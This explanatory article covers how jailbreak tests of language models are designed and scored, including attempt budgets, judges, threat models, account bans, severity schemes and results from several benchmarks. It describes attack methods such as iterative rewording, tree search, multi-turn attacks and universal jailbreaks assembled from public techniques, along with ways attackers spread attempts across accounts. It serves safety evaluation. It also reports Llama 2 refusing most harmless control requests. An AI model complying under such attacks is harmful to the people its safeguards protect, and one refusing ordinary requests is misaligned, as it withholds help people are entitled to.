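# Jailbreak tests that match real limits on prompt length, retries and account bans

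## What a jailbreak test measures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards should block. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help someone commit fraud or write malware. The companies that offer the models publish rules on what the models must not help with, and build safeguards to enforce them. Some jailbreaks are a few sentences of role play typed by hand, and others are strings of near-gibberish found by a computer search.

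A jailbreak test measures how often attacks get a model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers try attacks on a set of these requests and report the share that succeed, usually as one percentage. That percentage depends heavily on what the test allows the attacker to do. Many tests accept prompts of any length and allow retries without consequence, whereas companies that sell access to a chatbot typically limit prompt length and usage per person, and suspend accounts that look abusive. So a model can do badly in a test and still be fairly hard to misuse as a product, and the reverse also happens.

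### Layers of safeguards

Safeguards are the measures that keep a harmful request from getting a useful answer. Developers train the model on examples and human ratings until it declines harmful requests by itself, and these trained refusals remain part of the model wherever it runs. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call this a model-level defence, and they call the defences that a company adds around the model system-level. The main system-level defences are classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of misuse. An input classifier screens the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier screens the answer before the user sees it. Mazeika and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the most widely used defence in production. They still want trained refusals as well, because an output filter may miss harmful text once the model has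 begun cooperating with the attacker.

Other safeguards work after the model has answered. Monitoring software, and sometimes staff, review past conversations for misuse that isn't evident from any single message. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes defences that depend on an attacker's earlier behaviour as a less-explored line of work. Anthropic expects an attacker to try many prompts before one works, or to need many harmful answers to finish one task, and wants monitors that detect suspicious sets of queries. In account enforcement, the company acts on the findings by warning the user or by restricting or closing the account.

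A jailbreak test measures only the layers of defense that its requests pass through. Researchers who download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and attack it on their own machine test only its trained refusals. If they attack a model through a company's public interface, they may also test classifiers. The attacker does not risk losing an account in any of the standard benchmarks described below.

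### One test from start to finish

The test needs a list of harmful requests, and most researchers take theirs from a public set. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 requests written by a language model, many of them repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that the major providers all forbid, each specific enough to have a checkable answer. HarmBench has 510, and 110 of those come with an image. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, matched each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

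A request belongs in a jailbreak test only if answering it would break the provider's rules, which is easy to misjudge. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on when success rates can be compared, examines an earlier study that reported success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for "political activities", a category OpenAI's policy prohibited. It objects that the test prompts in that category did not represent what the policy forbids, so a model that answered them had not necessarily failed.

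The attack comes next. Chao and colleagues ran one in which a second language model rewords the request, reads the target's reply and rewords again. It followed 30 separate lines of rewording for up to three rounds each, so it could make up to 90 target calls per request. A target call is one response from the model under test. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether each response counts as a success. Chao and colleagues used another open-weight model, Llama-3-70B, as the judge and gave it written instructions. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the attack succeeded on 69 of the 100 requests and used 34 queries on average. Against GPT-4 it succeeded on 34 requests. Against Llama 2 it used 88 queries per request and never succeeded.

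The 69% is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which at least one allowed attempt succeeded. It is a share of requests, so it does not mean that 69% of the prompts worked; most of them may have failed. Since more attempts give more chances, the figure needs its attempt budget (B) beside it, the largest number of target calls that the test allows for one request:

ASR@B = requests with at least one success within B target calls ÷ all requests

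Definitions of attack success rate (ASR) vary. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that succeed, which equals a per-request success rate only when each request has a single test case.

The researchers had not added a filter in front of any of the models in that run. When Chao and colleagues screened prompts with a separate safety model, the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4 fell from 78% to 10%. But they were replaying prompts found against the unprotected model, and an attacker who adapted to the filter might do much better. They treat the success rate of such replays as a lower bound.

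The choice of judge can affect the result more than any of this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, gave them to three open models and translated the replies back. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when every response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model scored the attack's answers for how specific and convincing they were. When the researchers read one model's 50 final responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

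Nobody defends the phrase-matching rule as a measure of harm, but more careful judges also disagree with one another, partly because their makers want to measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the code it wrote would not run, because they want to separate a model's safety from its competence. Souly and colleagues want to know how much the response helps the attacker. Their judge scores a refusal as 0 and any other response as the average of its specificity and convincingness, each rated from 0 to 1.

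The choice between these rules matters because jailbroken models often answer worse than they normally do. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of its answers could change. The methods that were best at getting past refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that ignores quality will therefore overrate those methods. In *JailMeter* (2026), a comparison of eight judging methods on one set of responses, HarmBench's judge had a precision of 52.68%, so nearly half of the responses it marked as successes were not successes by the reference labels. Some of that gap probably comes from *JailMeter*'s stricter criterion, which requires a complete answer, and the rest from the judge's mistakes.

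### Repeatable and realistic

A jailbreak test is repeatable if other people who run it get the same number. It is realistic if that number also holds for a deployed product, with the safeguards and limits its users face. Researchers want both, but much of what improves one makes the other worse.

Even a simple jailbreak test is hard to repeat. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on one model under several set-ups that a competent researcher might have chosen. The set-ups differed in details such as number format and the exact template around the user's message. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without the system message (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation). Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could shift ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching rules that earlier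 papers used.

Benchmark builders respond by holding as many test conditions constant as they can. Chao and colleagues archive the prompts and responses, cut responses at 150 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and set the model to pick the most likely next token every time, so that the same prompt should give the same answer. They chose an open-weight judge over GPT-4, which was about as accurate, partly because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly warns that choices unrelated to the attacks could affect the results, and nobody could then tell whether a system was more robust or had just been measured differently.

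Several of these choices make the test less like real use of the product. Chat services usually choose tokens with some randomness, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a model that looks safe when it always picks the likeliest token may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in use. Archived prompts also become outdated. One popular hand-written jailbreak in the JailbreakBench archive succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had patched it. Anyone can repeat that result, but it gives little idea of how GPT-4 would fare against an attack OpenAI had not seen.

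Jailbreak tests also mostly leave out limits on the attacker. JailbreakBench formally defines a successful attack as any prompt, from the set of all token sequences "of arbitrary length", that makes the judge return true. The definition includes no limit on the number of tries and no mention of customer accounts. The paper's results table compares the success rates of attacks that averaged anywhere from 2 to 256,000 queries per request, although a fair comparison would need equal budgets.

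An invented example shows how a test without limits can overstate the risk to one product. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, whatever the request, and that tries are independent. A test that allows 90 tries per request will report an ASR of about 60%, so an attacker with a list of 100 requests would get about 60 harmful answers. Now suppose the same model runs in a product whose monitor flags every attempt and whose operator closes an account at the tenth flag. An attacker with one account has ten tries in all, which gives them roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting even one harmful answer. The 60% figure is still right for someone running a copy of the model on their own hardware, but not for someone attacking it through the product.

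Real results follow the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues tried their 37 methods on GPT-4o, the best single method averaged 0.74 out of 1 on their scale. An attacker who tried all 37 on every request and kept the best answer each time would have averaged 0.95. That attacker would send at least 37 versions of each forbidden request, and Beyer and colleagues note that providers can more easily filter a long run of very similar prompts.

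Single-attempt tests err the other way, by missing answers that repeated tries would get. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 AdvBench requests in the original wording, without a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, the usefulness judge counted no answer as a success. When they sent each one 100 times, with the same ordinary amount of randomness, half of the requests got at least one successful answer. The zero in the single-attempt test was weak evidence of safety. If every request had the same 0.7% chance of success per try, about half would succeed within 100 tries, but a test that tried each of the 50 once would still find no successes about seven times in ten.

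The 50% figure is uncertain. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, a judge that reads 100 responses has 100 chances to make a mistake, and nobody checked this judge's verdicts against human ones. Llama 2 is also an old, small model. But it is hard to dispute that a single-try test understates the risk for a product that lets people press "regenerate" all day, since that product is closer to the 100-try test.

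### Realistic, differential harm

Besides retries and accounts, a jailbreak test can differ from real misuse in how useful the answers are to an attacker. In Anthropic's 2025 recommendations, its researchers say they ultimately care whether a model's answers are useful enough to enable dangerous misuse, not whether it answers every question it would normally refuse. They ask for benchmarks of "realistic, differential harm", where "differential" refers to what an attacker can do with the model that they could not do with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

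By that standard, much of the usual material is weak. One of the HarmBench researchers tried a short Google search on 20 random requests from each of several sets, and found answers to half of those from AdvBench but none of the HarmBench requests that come with their own background documents. This was one person and a small sample, but the gap is large. StrongREJECT deliberately uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes the responses easy to grade and safe to publish. A success on such a question shows that the safeguards failed, but it is poor evidence that anyone became more dangerous.

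Anthropic also asks for harmful uses that a real attacker would need a model for, such as attacking a specific piece of software, but not cutting down a stop sign. And it wants to know how widely each jailbreak works, because a malicious project may take many queries. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, will finish such a project faster than one who has to find a new jailbreak for each query.

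The last item on the list is benchmarks that track which attacks humans would find against a given set of defences, "using differing amounts of resources". Anthropic would value these because humans often come up with simple attacks that automated pipelines miss. A hobbyist with a free account and one evening will not find the same jailbreaks as a paid team with months, so a single ASR cannot describe both. JailbreakBench records the queries and tokens that its automated attacks used, which gives some indication of the resources needed, but a program's query count doesn't show which attacks a person would have thought to try.

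## Which attacker a limit describes

Each limit in a jailbreak test reflects an assumption about the attacker. Allowing 90 target calls per request assumes that the attacker can ask for the same harmful thing 90 times without losing their account. Capping length at 2,000 tokens assumes that they are using a product that accepts no more. Nobody can say whether either limit is too tight or too loose until the testers write down which attacker they mean. Security researchers call this written statement a threat model, and it records who the attacker is, what access they have and what resources they can use.

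Researchers who attack image classifiers often use a threat model in which the attacker may alter the picture only by a small fixed amount. This limit makes results easy to compare, but Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that it is unrealistic, because a real attacker normally faces no such bound. Attempt budgets can be unrealistic too. The 90 calls in the JailbreakBench test came from the design of the attack, not from any product's limit on tries.

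### What goes into a threat model

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want a threat model to specify how many malicious users there are, what computing resources they have, whether they know which model they are talking to, how much access they have to it, and whether they can query it repeatedly. For a chat product, this means specifying the attacker's access route, skill, money, number of accounts, and what they see after a refusal.

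The access route matters most because it determines which limits the attacker faces. On a consumer chat service, a person types into an app whose owner sets the standing instructions and the degree of randomness. On a developer interface, the attacker can automate requests and often change those settings, and the company bills by the token. Many businesses also build products on another company's model, such as an airline's booking assistant. The model's provider may then see only one customer, the airline, and so can't ban an individual passenger. Some providers also offer looser safeguards to people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

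| Access route | Limits that usually bind | Limits that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Message allowance, input cap in the app, account suspension | Price, where there is a free tier |
| Developer interface | Price per token, request rate, account suspension | Length cap, often close to the most the model can read |
| A business's own product | The business's input cap, topic filter and user limits | The provider's bans, which would hit the business |
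| Vetted access | Identity checks, contracts, review of use | Classifiers, where the provider has relaxed them |
| Own copy of an open-weight model | Computing cost | Everything else in this table |

The last row is there because an attacker who can download the model has no account to lose. Wang and colleagues say that tests of such models should assume the attacker can fine-tune them, that is, continue training them on examples the attacker chooses. A few rounds of fine-tuning are generally enough to break the safeguards, so a test that limits the number of prompt attempts measures little of what this attacker can do.

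The route can also change which version of the model the attacker gets. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests that Cisco, a networking and security company, ran on 15 closed models. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation, attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, which is the default, and about half as often with the mode on. Developers can choose that setting, but people using someone else's product usually can't. A threat model that names only "Grok 4.1 Fast" therefore omits a setting that changed the success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

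Skill needs two entries, since a person can be good at the harmful task and bad at manipulating chatbots, or the other way round. Anthropic separates them in the severity scheme that comes up below: one of its scores concerns offensive cyber expertise and another concerns expertise with language models. How much the expertise with models matters is visible in results from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On Grok 4.5 the random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert ones 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 18 and 231. (The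 press release words the expert figures as if they included the random ones, but its totals of 448 and 249 fit only if they don't.)

If each attack counts at most once, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. A budget that would stop most beginners would hardly slow down someone who knows which techniques to combine.

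Money pays for computing, higher usage limits and skilled people's time. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from about $58 on Grok 4.5 to more than $14,200 on the two models where it found none. The number of accounts matters because it multiplies every per-account limit. On the invented product from the previous section, which closes an account at the tenth flag, an attacker with one account had roughly a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer. With five accounts the chance rises to about 39%, and with twenty to about 87%. A tester who sets the limit at ten tries is assuming that the attacker has one account, or that the company can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

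The entry that testers most easily forget is what the attacker sees after a refusal. A product may show the model's own explanation, a fixed error message, or an answer cut off halfway by an output classifier. The rewording attack that Chao and colleagues ran depends on these replies. If testers give the attacker the model's raw answer when a customer would see only an error message, the attacker can learn more from the test than from the product.

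Cisco's study gives some idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. It compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25%, and against Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude models resisted single messages best, but attacks in conversations still succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. The ranking of the models also changed. Some of the increase must come from having more tries rather than from responding well to refusals. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages, which extra turns alone can't explain, because they don't hurt the attacker. The two tests must also have differed in their attacks or requests, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of feedback.

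### Search phase and use phase

In the search phase, an attacker looks for a jailbreak that works, and in the use phase they apply it to the harmful requests they care about. A retry limit mostly constrains the search phase, so the same attacker can be nearly free of it in the use phase.

Suppose first that the attacker has to search on the live product. Finding a universal jailbreak takes S target calls, and afterwards each of n harmful requests takes u calls on average:

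calls for the whole project = S + n × u

With invented figures of S = 500, n = 100 and u = 1.25, the project takes 625 calls, and the first 500 produce nothing the attacker can use. On the product that closes accounts at the tenth flag, an attacker whose every attempt is flagged gets ten attempts per account. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the jailbreak, one account gives the attacker about a 2% chance of success.

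A separate attempt budget for each request is a poor model of an attacker who searches live. Five tries on each of 100 requests adds up to 500 calls, and a sensible attacker would use them all on one search. A test of live searching should therefore start from a total, which is the number of calls an account can make before it is banned, multiplied by the number of accounts in the threat model. The attacker can divide that total among the requests as they like, so the attempt budget B for a single request is the number of calls they choose to use on it. The result is the share of requests they have got answered when the total runs out.

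If the attacker arrives with a working jailbreak, S is zero. A jailbreak with u = 1.25 works on 80% of tries, so the same account would get about eight harmful answers from the same ten tries. Limiting each request to two tries would change almost nothing, since at least one of two tries would succeed 96% of the time. The account limit still restricts how many answers the attacker gets, but only if the monitor notices the misuse. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may raise no flag, and then only the ordinary usage allowance limits the attacker.

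For this attacker, a small attempt budget is realistic, perhaps one to three calls per request. The hard part is choosing the attacks, because the tester has to start with good ones. These should include published jailbreaks, jailbreaks that worked on other models, and ideally some found by searching the same model without limits. Testers who write a few weak prompts, try each one once and report a low attack success rate (ASR) have modelled an attacker who neither searched for jailbreaks nor borrowed existing ones.

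How often attackers can skip the search depends on the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of its tests, reports that some working jailbreaks were built from material a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. The guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that attackers had found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. However, the same FAR.AI search found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Borrowed jailbreaks can also fail outright, as the popular one from the JailbreakBench archive did on GPT-4.

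Retry limits do very little to protect a model like Grok 4.5, as FAR.AI found it in July 2026, because an attacker can assemble a working jailbreak from public parts. Public parts were not enough against the two models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks. An attacker probably has to search for something new to break those models, and retry limits make that search slower and more expensive.

One patient person who faces no limits can find a jailbreak and share it with everyone else, which is a good reason not to rely on retry limits alone, even on strong models. The limits still help because the company can also find and patch a jailbreak that circulates widely, and attackers then have to search for a new one under the limits. Retry limits are therefore more useful to a company that patches within days than to one that takes months.

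Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, publishes a figure close to the use phase. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attack breaks a model's chemical or biological safeguards "within one attempt". The chemical figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions, so the figure roughly describes a person who tries someone else's good attack once. It doesn't cover a person who keeps trying, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that the same tracker found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

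### Testing the whole deployment

Wang and colleagues think most jailbreak research studies the wrong thing. They distinguish between a model (the neural network), a product (an application that people use) and a system (the product together with its monitoring, engineers and users). They want researchers to start from what a particular product must not do, attack it as a real adversary would, and then test the whole system, because a company can detect and ban people at that level.

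They therefore say that realistic attacks on a model behind a company's interface should assume limited queries, since the company may patch the model or ban the user. They are responding to attacks that send unlimited queries and don't hide their purpose. They also want researchers to prioritize conversations over single messages, because training a model to resist single-message jailbreaks still leaves it highly vulnerable in conversations, single messages are easier to filter, and companies can quickly patch the individual tricks that get through.

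Cisco's results support the first reason. FAR.AI's results suggest the last one is optimistic, at least as a description of what companies do, because a company that can patch something quickly may still not have done it. The techniques that jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were public, and other developers had already defended against them.

The bigger difficulty is who can run a system-level test. An outside researcher can't see a company's monitors, and could measure account bans only by attacking the live service until the company closed their accounts. The company can run the test properly, but then everyone else has to trust its report. Wang and colleagues don't solve this, but they make a helpful suggestion that testers who control the safeguards try them both together, as deployed, and one at a time. A strong layer can hide a weak one, and a classifier that catches exactly the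 requests the model already refuses may add nothing.

Testers can do the same for limits by running one set of attacks with the product's retry and length limits and again without them, and publishing both figures. Readers can then see how much of the product's safety comes from the limits and how much would remain against an attacker who can get around them. Outsiders can also repeat the run without limits more easily, because it doesn't require a copy of the company's enforcement system.

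Scale AI's later guidance imitates real use more closely. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, since that is how attackers use it, and having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. It also reports that the leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. These differences matter for the threat model because attackers can change products. A tight limit on one service may only send a person to a weaker model, in which case the limit prevents only the extra harm they could have done with the stronger one.

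*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations, including rules for what companies should report about biological misuse. Companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and a count of harmless prompts blocked by mistake. They would report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when someone does. They would say how the requirements tighten as models give more help with biology, and how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Vetted researchers would have trusted-access programmes, with extra oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

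The most important recommendation for test limits is to report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model. The same model may have different safeguards on a free tier, a developer interface and a partner's platform, so one figure can't cover all of them. GovAI's researchers accept that current evaluations mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring. They sketch a way to combine results from all the layers into "safeguard levels", which would describe the kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. The proposal is preliminary and comes from a technical report without formal peer review.

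Companies can compare scores only if they all test under the same limits, but a result for one deployment has to use that deployment's own limits. It is probably most practical to report two figures, one at a fixed attempt budget that every company uses and one at the budget the product allows. A company with four access routes and three kinds of attacker to consider has twelve combinations to test, so it would make sense to start with the route that gives the most access and the attacker most likely to use it.

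### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

A threat model also helps a company decide how urgent a jailbreak is once someone has found it. Outside researchers and companies often disagree about this. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that AI labs listen to reports but contest their severity and don't guarantee that they will act on them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks, so this is one side's account.

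Two schemes for scoring jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks appeared in 2026. Anthropic published a draft in July, after an incident that had made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released version 1.0 of its own scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum set a deadline of 21 December 2026 for comments and advised against relying on the scheme before then. The article also describes the Forum's scoring, and Kumari's *Explained*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, lists the same four factors.

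| What the score covers | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 (each factor 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain: the top score of 4 means expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Capability gain: 0 means nothing beyond existing tools, 3 means about what a model without safeguards could do |
| Range of uses | Breadth: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
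| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization: starts from the point where the attacker has the "recipe" | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Effort to get it | Discoverability: full score if it is public, 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |

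Tom's Hardware notes the obvious similarity between the two schemes, but says nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. Capability gain, meaning the help the attacker gets, matters most in both. Anthropic stops scoring if it is zero, and the Forum uses it to set both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

Both schemes also measure that gain against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

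Anthropic and the Forum differ mainly in how they reach a final score. Anthropic adds its four scores to get a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance when no fix is available soon, but may not lower it. The Forum groups its factors into severity and likelihood and adds the two to get a rating from low to critical. A score of zero on the Forum's scale means only that the company should handle the jailbreak under its ordinary policies, not that it is harmless.

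Three of the four factors match parts of a jailbreak test. Breadth, or capability scope, is close to the universality that FAR.AI measured. Ease of weaponization, or ease of deployment, belongs to the use phase, because Anthropic scores it for an attacker who already has the jailbreak. Discoverability, or ease of discovery, belongs to the search phase, which the usual tests measure least well. An ASR at a given attempt budget measures how many of an attacker's requests got answered, but not how long it took to find the method, who found it, or how many people tried and gave up.

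To measure ease of discovery, a tester would first check whether the jailbreak is already public or easy to assemble from public parts. If so, it scores at or near the top, even if it was hard to invent. FAR.AI's random combinations of published techniques are a good way to check, since they show what an attacker can achieve with almost no judgement.

If no public jailbreak works, the tester needs a documented search for a new one. The record should include the searchers' skill, hours, calls to the target, spending and any special access, as well as the searches that failed. If ten people look for a jailbreak and only one finds it, in an hour, a report of "found in one hour" makes it sound easy to find even though nine people failed.

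Special access needs care because testers often have more of it than attackers. A company's own team may work without classifiers or account bans, and its records will then understate the effort a customer would need. Target calls are more useful here than hours because readers can convert them into accounts used. Suppose a tester found a jailbreak in 400 calls with no risk of suspension. On the invented product that closes each account at its tenth flag, the same search would use up 40 accounts if the monitor caught every attempt, and about four if it caught one in ten.

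Anthropic's discoverability score depends partly on who knows about a jailbreak, which no search can measure. A jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if that person found it in an afternoon. In the Forum's scheme, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a zero requires an expensive search or unusual access, so an easy but secret jailbreak would presumably score higher. The Forum's rule is easier to test because the result doesn't depend on who currently knows about the jailbreak. Anthropic's score is probably a better measure of the immediate danger, but it can go from zero to the maximum on the day somebody posts the method online.

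## Counting attempts and judging success

Two teams can give an attacker the same 50 tries per harmful request, test the same model and still report very different success rates. One team may count ten responses that arrive together as a single try, while the other counts them as ten. One may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while the other counts only answers that would help someone do harm. A test that limits retries therefore needs written rules for what uses up a try and what counts as a success.

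### What uses up a try

An attempt is one call to the system under test for one harmful request, so each response the system returns counts as a try. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete counting rules. It counts every independently generated response, including refusals, blocked responses, failed generations and the practice calls that some attacks make before they start on the real request. It logs calls to the attacker's own model and to the judge separately.

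The unit for counting attempts is the target call, a query to the model under attack, because every attack on a closed model has to make these calls and anyone can count them. Providers also ration them. A budget could instead be set in money or computation (usually measured in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computer performs), but outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses.

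He and colleagues don't cover conversations and say little about calls that fail before reaching the provider. The table adds rules for those cases, chosen to keep the count close to what the provider would see.

| Event | Target calls charged |
|---|---|
| One message, one reply | 1 |
| One message, ten replies returned together | 10 |
| A conversation with five replies | 5 |
| A refusal, or a reply that a classifier blocks | 1 |
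| A prompt that an input classifier blocks before the model runs | 1 |
| A lost connection, where the provider never received the prompt | 0, but logged |
| An automatic resend that reaches the provider | 1 more |
| Practice calls before the real request | 1 each |
| Calls to the attacker's own model or to the judge | 0, logged separately |

Each reply in a conversation counts as one call because a chat service typically counts every message against the user's allowance, and a monitor can read each one. If testers counted a five-reply conversation as one try, an attacker with a limit of 50 tries could send 250 messages. The judge should still read the whole conversation, since an attacker can collect a harmful answer in pieces that each look harmless.

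Ten replies to one prompt count as ten attempts because each reply gives the attacker another chance to succeed. But a monitor that scores only prompts would record one suspicious message, so a test that also simulates account bans needs a separate count of prompts sent.

The count includes every response the model generates, even those the judge never reads. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one rewriting attack had a budget of 25 because it could generate 25 responses per request, although it submitted only the final five for judging.

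Sometimes the provider suspends the tester's account partway through. This happened often enough that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, left out commercial models, partly because interrupted runs could have biased its results. If the test is meant to simulate a deployment, the suspension is part of the result, and the requests the attacker never reached count as unsuccessful. In a test meant to measure the model alone, those requests have no result, and the tester should report how many there were.

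He and colleagues stop working on a request at the first success, as many testers do. This saves calls and lets a single run give the success rate at every smaller budget. For example, a request that first succeeds on the seventh call counts as a success for any budget of seven or more calls and a failure for any smaller one. Testers have to rerun an attack at each budget if it plans around its total, for example by trying many rewordings in the first round because it has 100 calls to use.

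Early stopping also lets testers report the average number of target calls used per request, counting the full call limit for requests that never succeed. This average can only be interpreted alongside the limit, because a request that always fails adds 20 calls to the total when the limit is 20 and 100 calls when it is 100.

### The chance of success over many tries

ASR@B, the share of requests with at least one success within B target calls, can only rise as B grows. To see how fast, suppose each try on a request succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the other tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

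P(success within K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this gives a 1% chance of success for one try, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, even though the attack is equally effective per try in all three cases.

When the chance p that a single try succeeds is small, an attacker needs roughly 0.7 ÷ p tries for an even chance of at least one success. That is 69 tries at p = 1% and about 690 at p = 0.1%. If a developer cuts p by a factor of ten, the attacker needs ten times as many tries, which helps most on a product that closes accounts after a few dozen flags.

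Real attacks often break the assumption that tries are independent. Repeating an identical prompt adds nothing if the model always picks the most likely next token. An attack that adapts to each refusal may be more likely to succeed on later tries. Requests also differ in difficulty, so testers can't expect the right ASR from putting an average p into the formula.

### Rankings that change with the budget

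He and colleagues used their counting rules to rerun eleven published attacks. Three used fixed templates written by hand, and one sent many randomly altered copies of the request. In the other seven, a second language model wrote or rewrote the prompts. Each attack could call the target model up to 100 times per request, though the fixed templates ran out after five or eight calls. The researchers tested the attacks on four open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses.

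On one of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B, the random-variation attack did worse than a tree-search attack, which tries several rewordings at once and drops the weak ones. With five tries per HarmBench request, tree search succeeded on 60.5% of requests and random variation on 43.5%. With 100 tries, random variation was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. The averages over all five models on the JailbreakBench requests show the same crossing:

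| Attack type | B = 1 | B = 5 | B = 10 | B = 30 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Random variation | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rewording after each refusal | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

The last row shows the kind of attack Chao and colleagues ran for JailbreakBench. Of the eight attacks that could use the whole budget, it ranked last with one try, third with five and sixth with 100.

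Comparing the strength of attacks makes little sense without stating how many tries the attacker gets, and the threat model should set that number. For a product that closes accounts at the tenth flag, the success rates at five and ten tries matter most. For an open-weight model that anyone can download, the success rates at 100 tries matter more, and even 100 is low.

Counting only target calls also leaves out the calls an attack makes to the attacker's own model. On Llama 3.1 8B, one rewriting attack reached a 60% success rate with a single target call per request, but it first made about 17 calls to the attacker's model. The attack that rewords after each refusal needed 13 target calls and about seven attacker calls. An attacker with a decent computer and a provider that bans accounts quickly would choose the first attack, while someone with no account to lose might choose the second.

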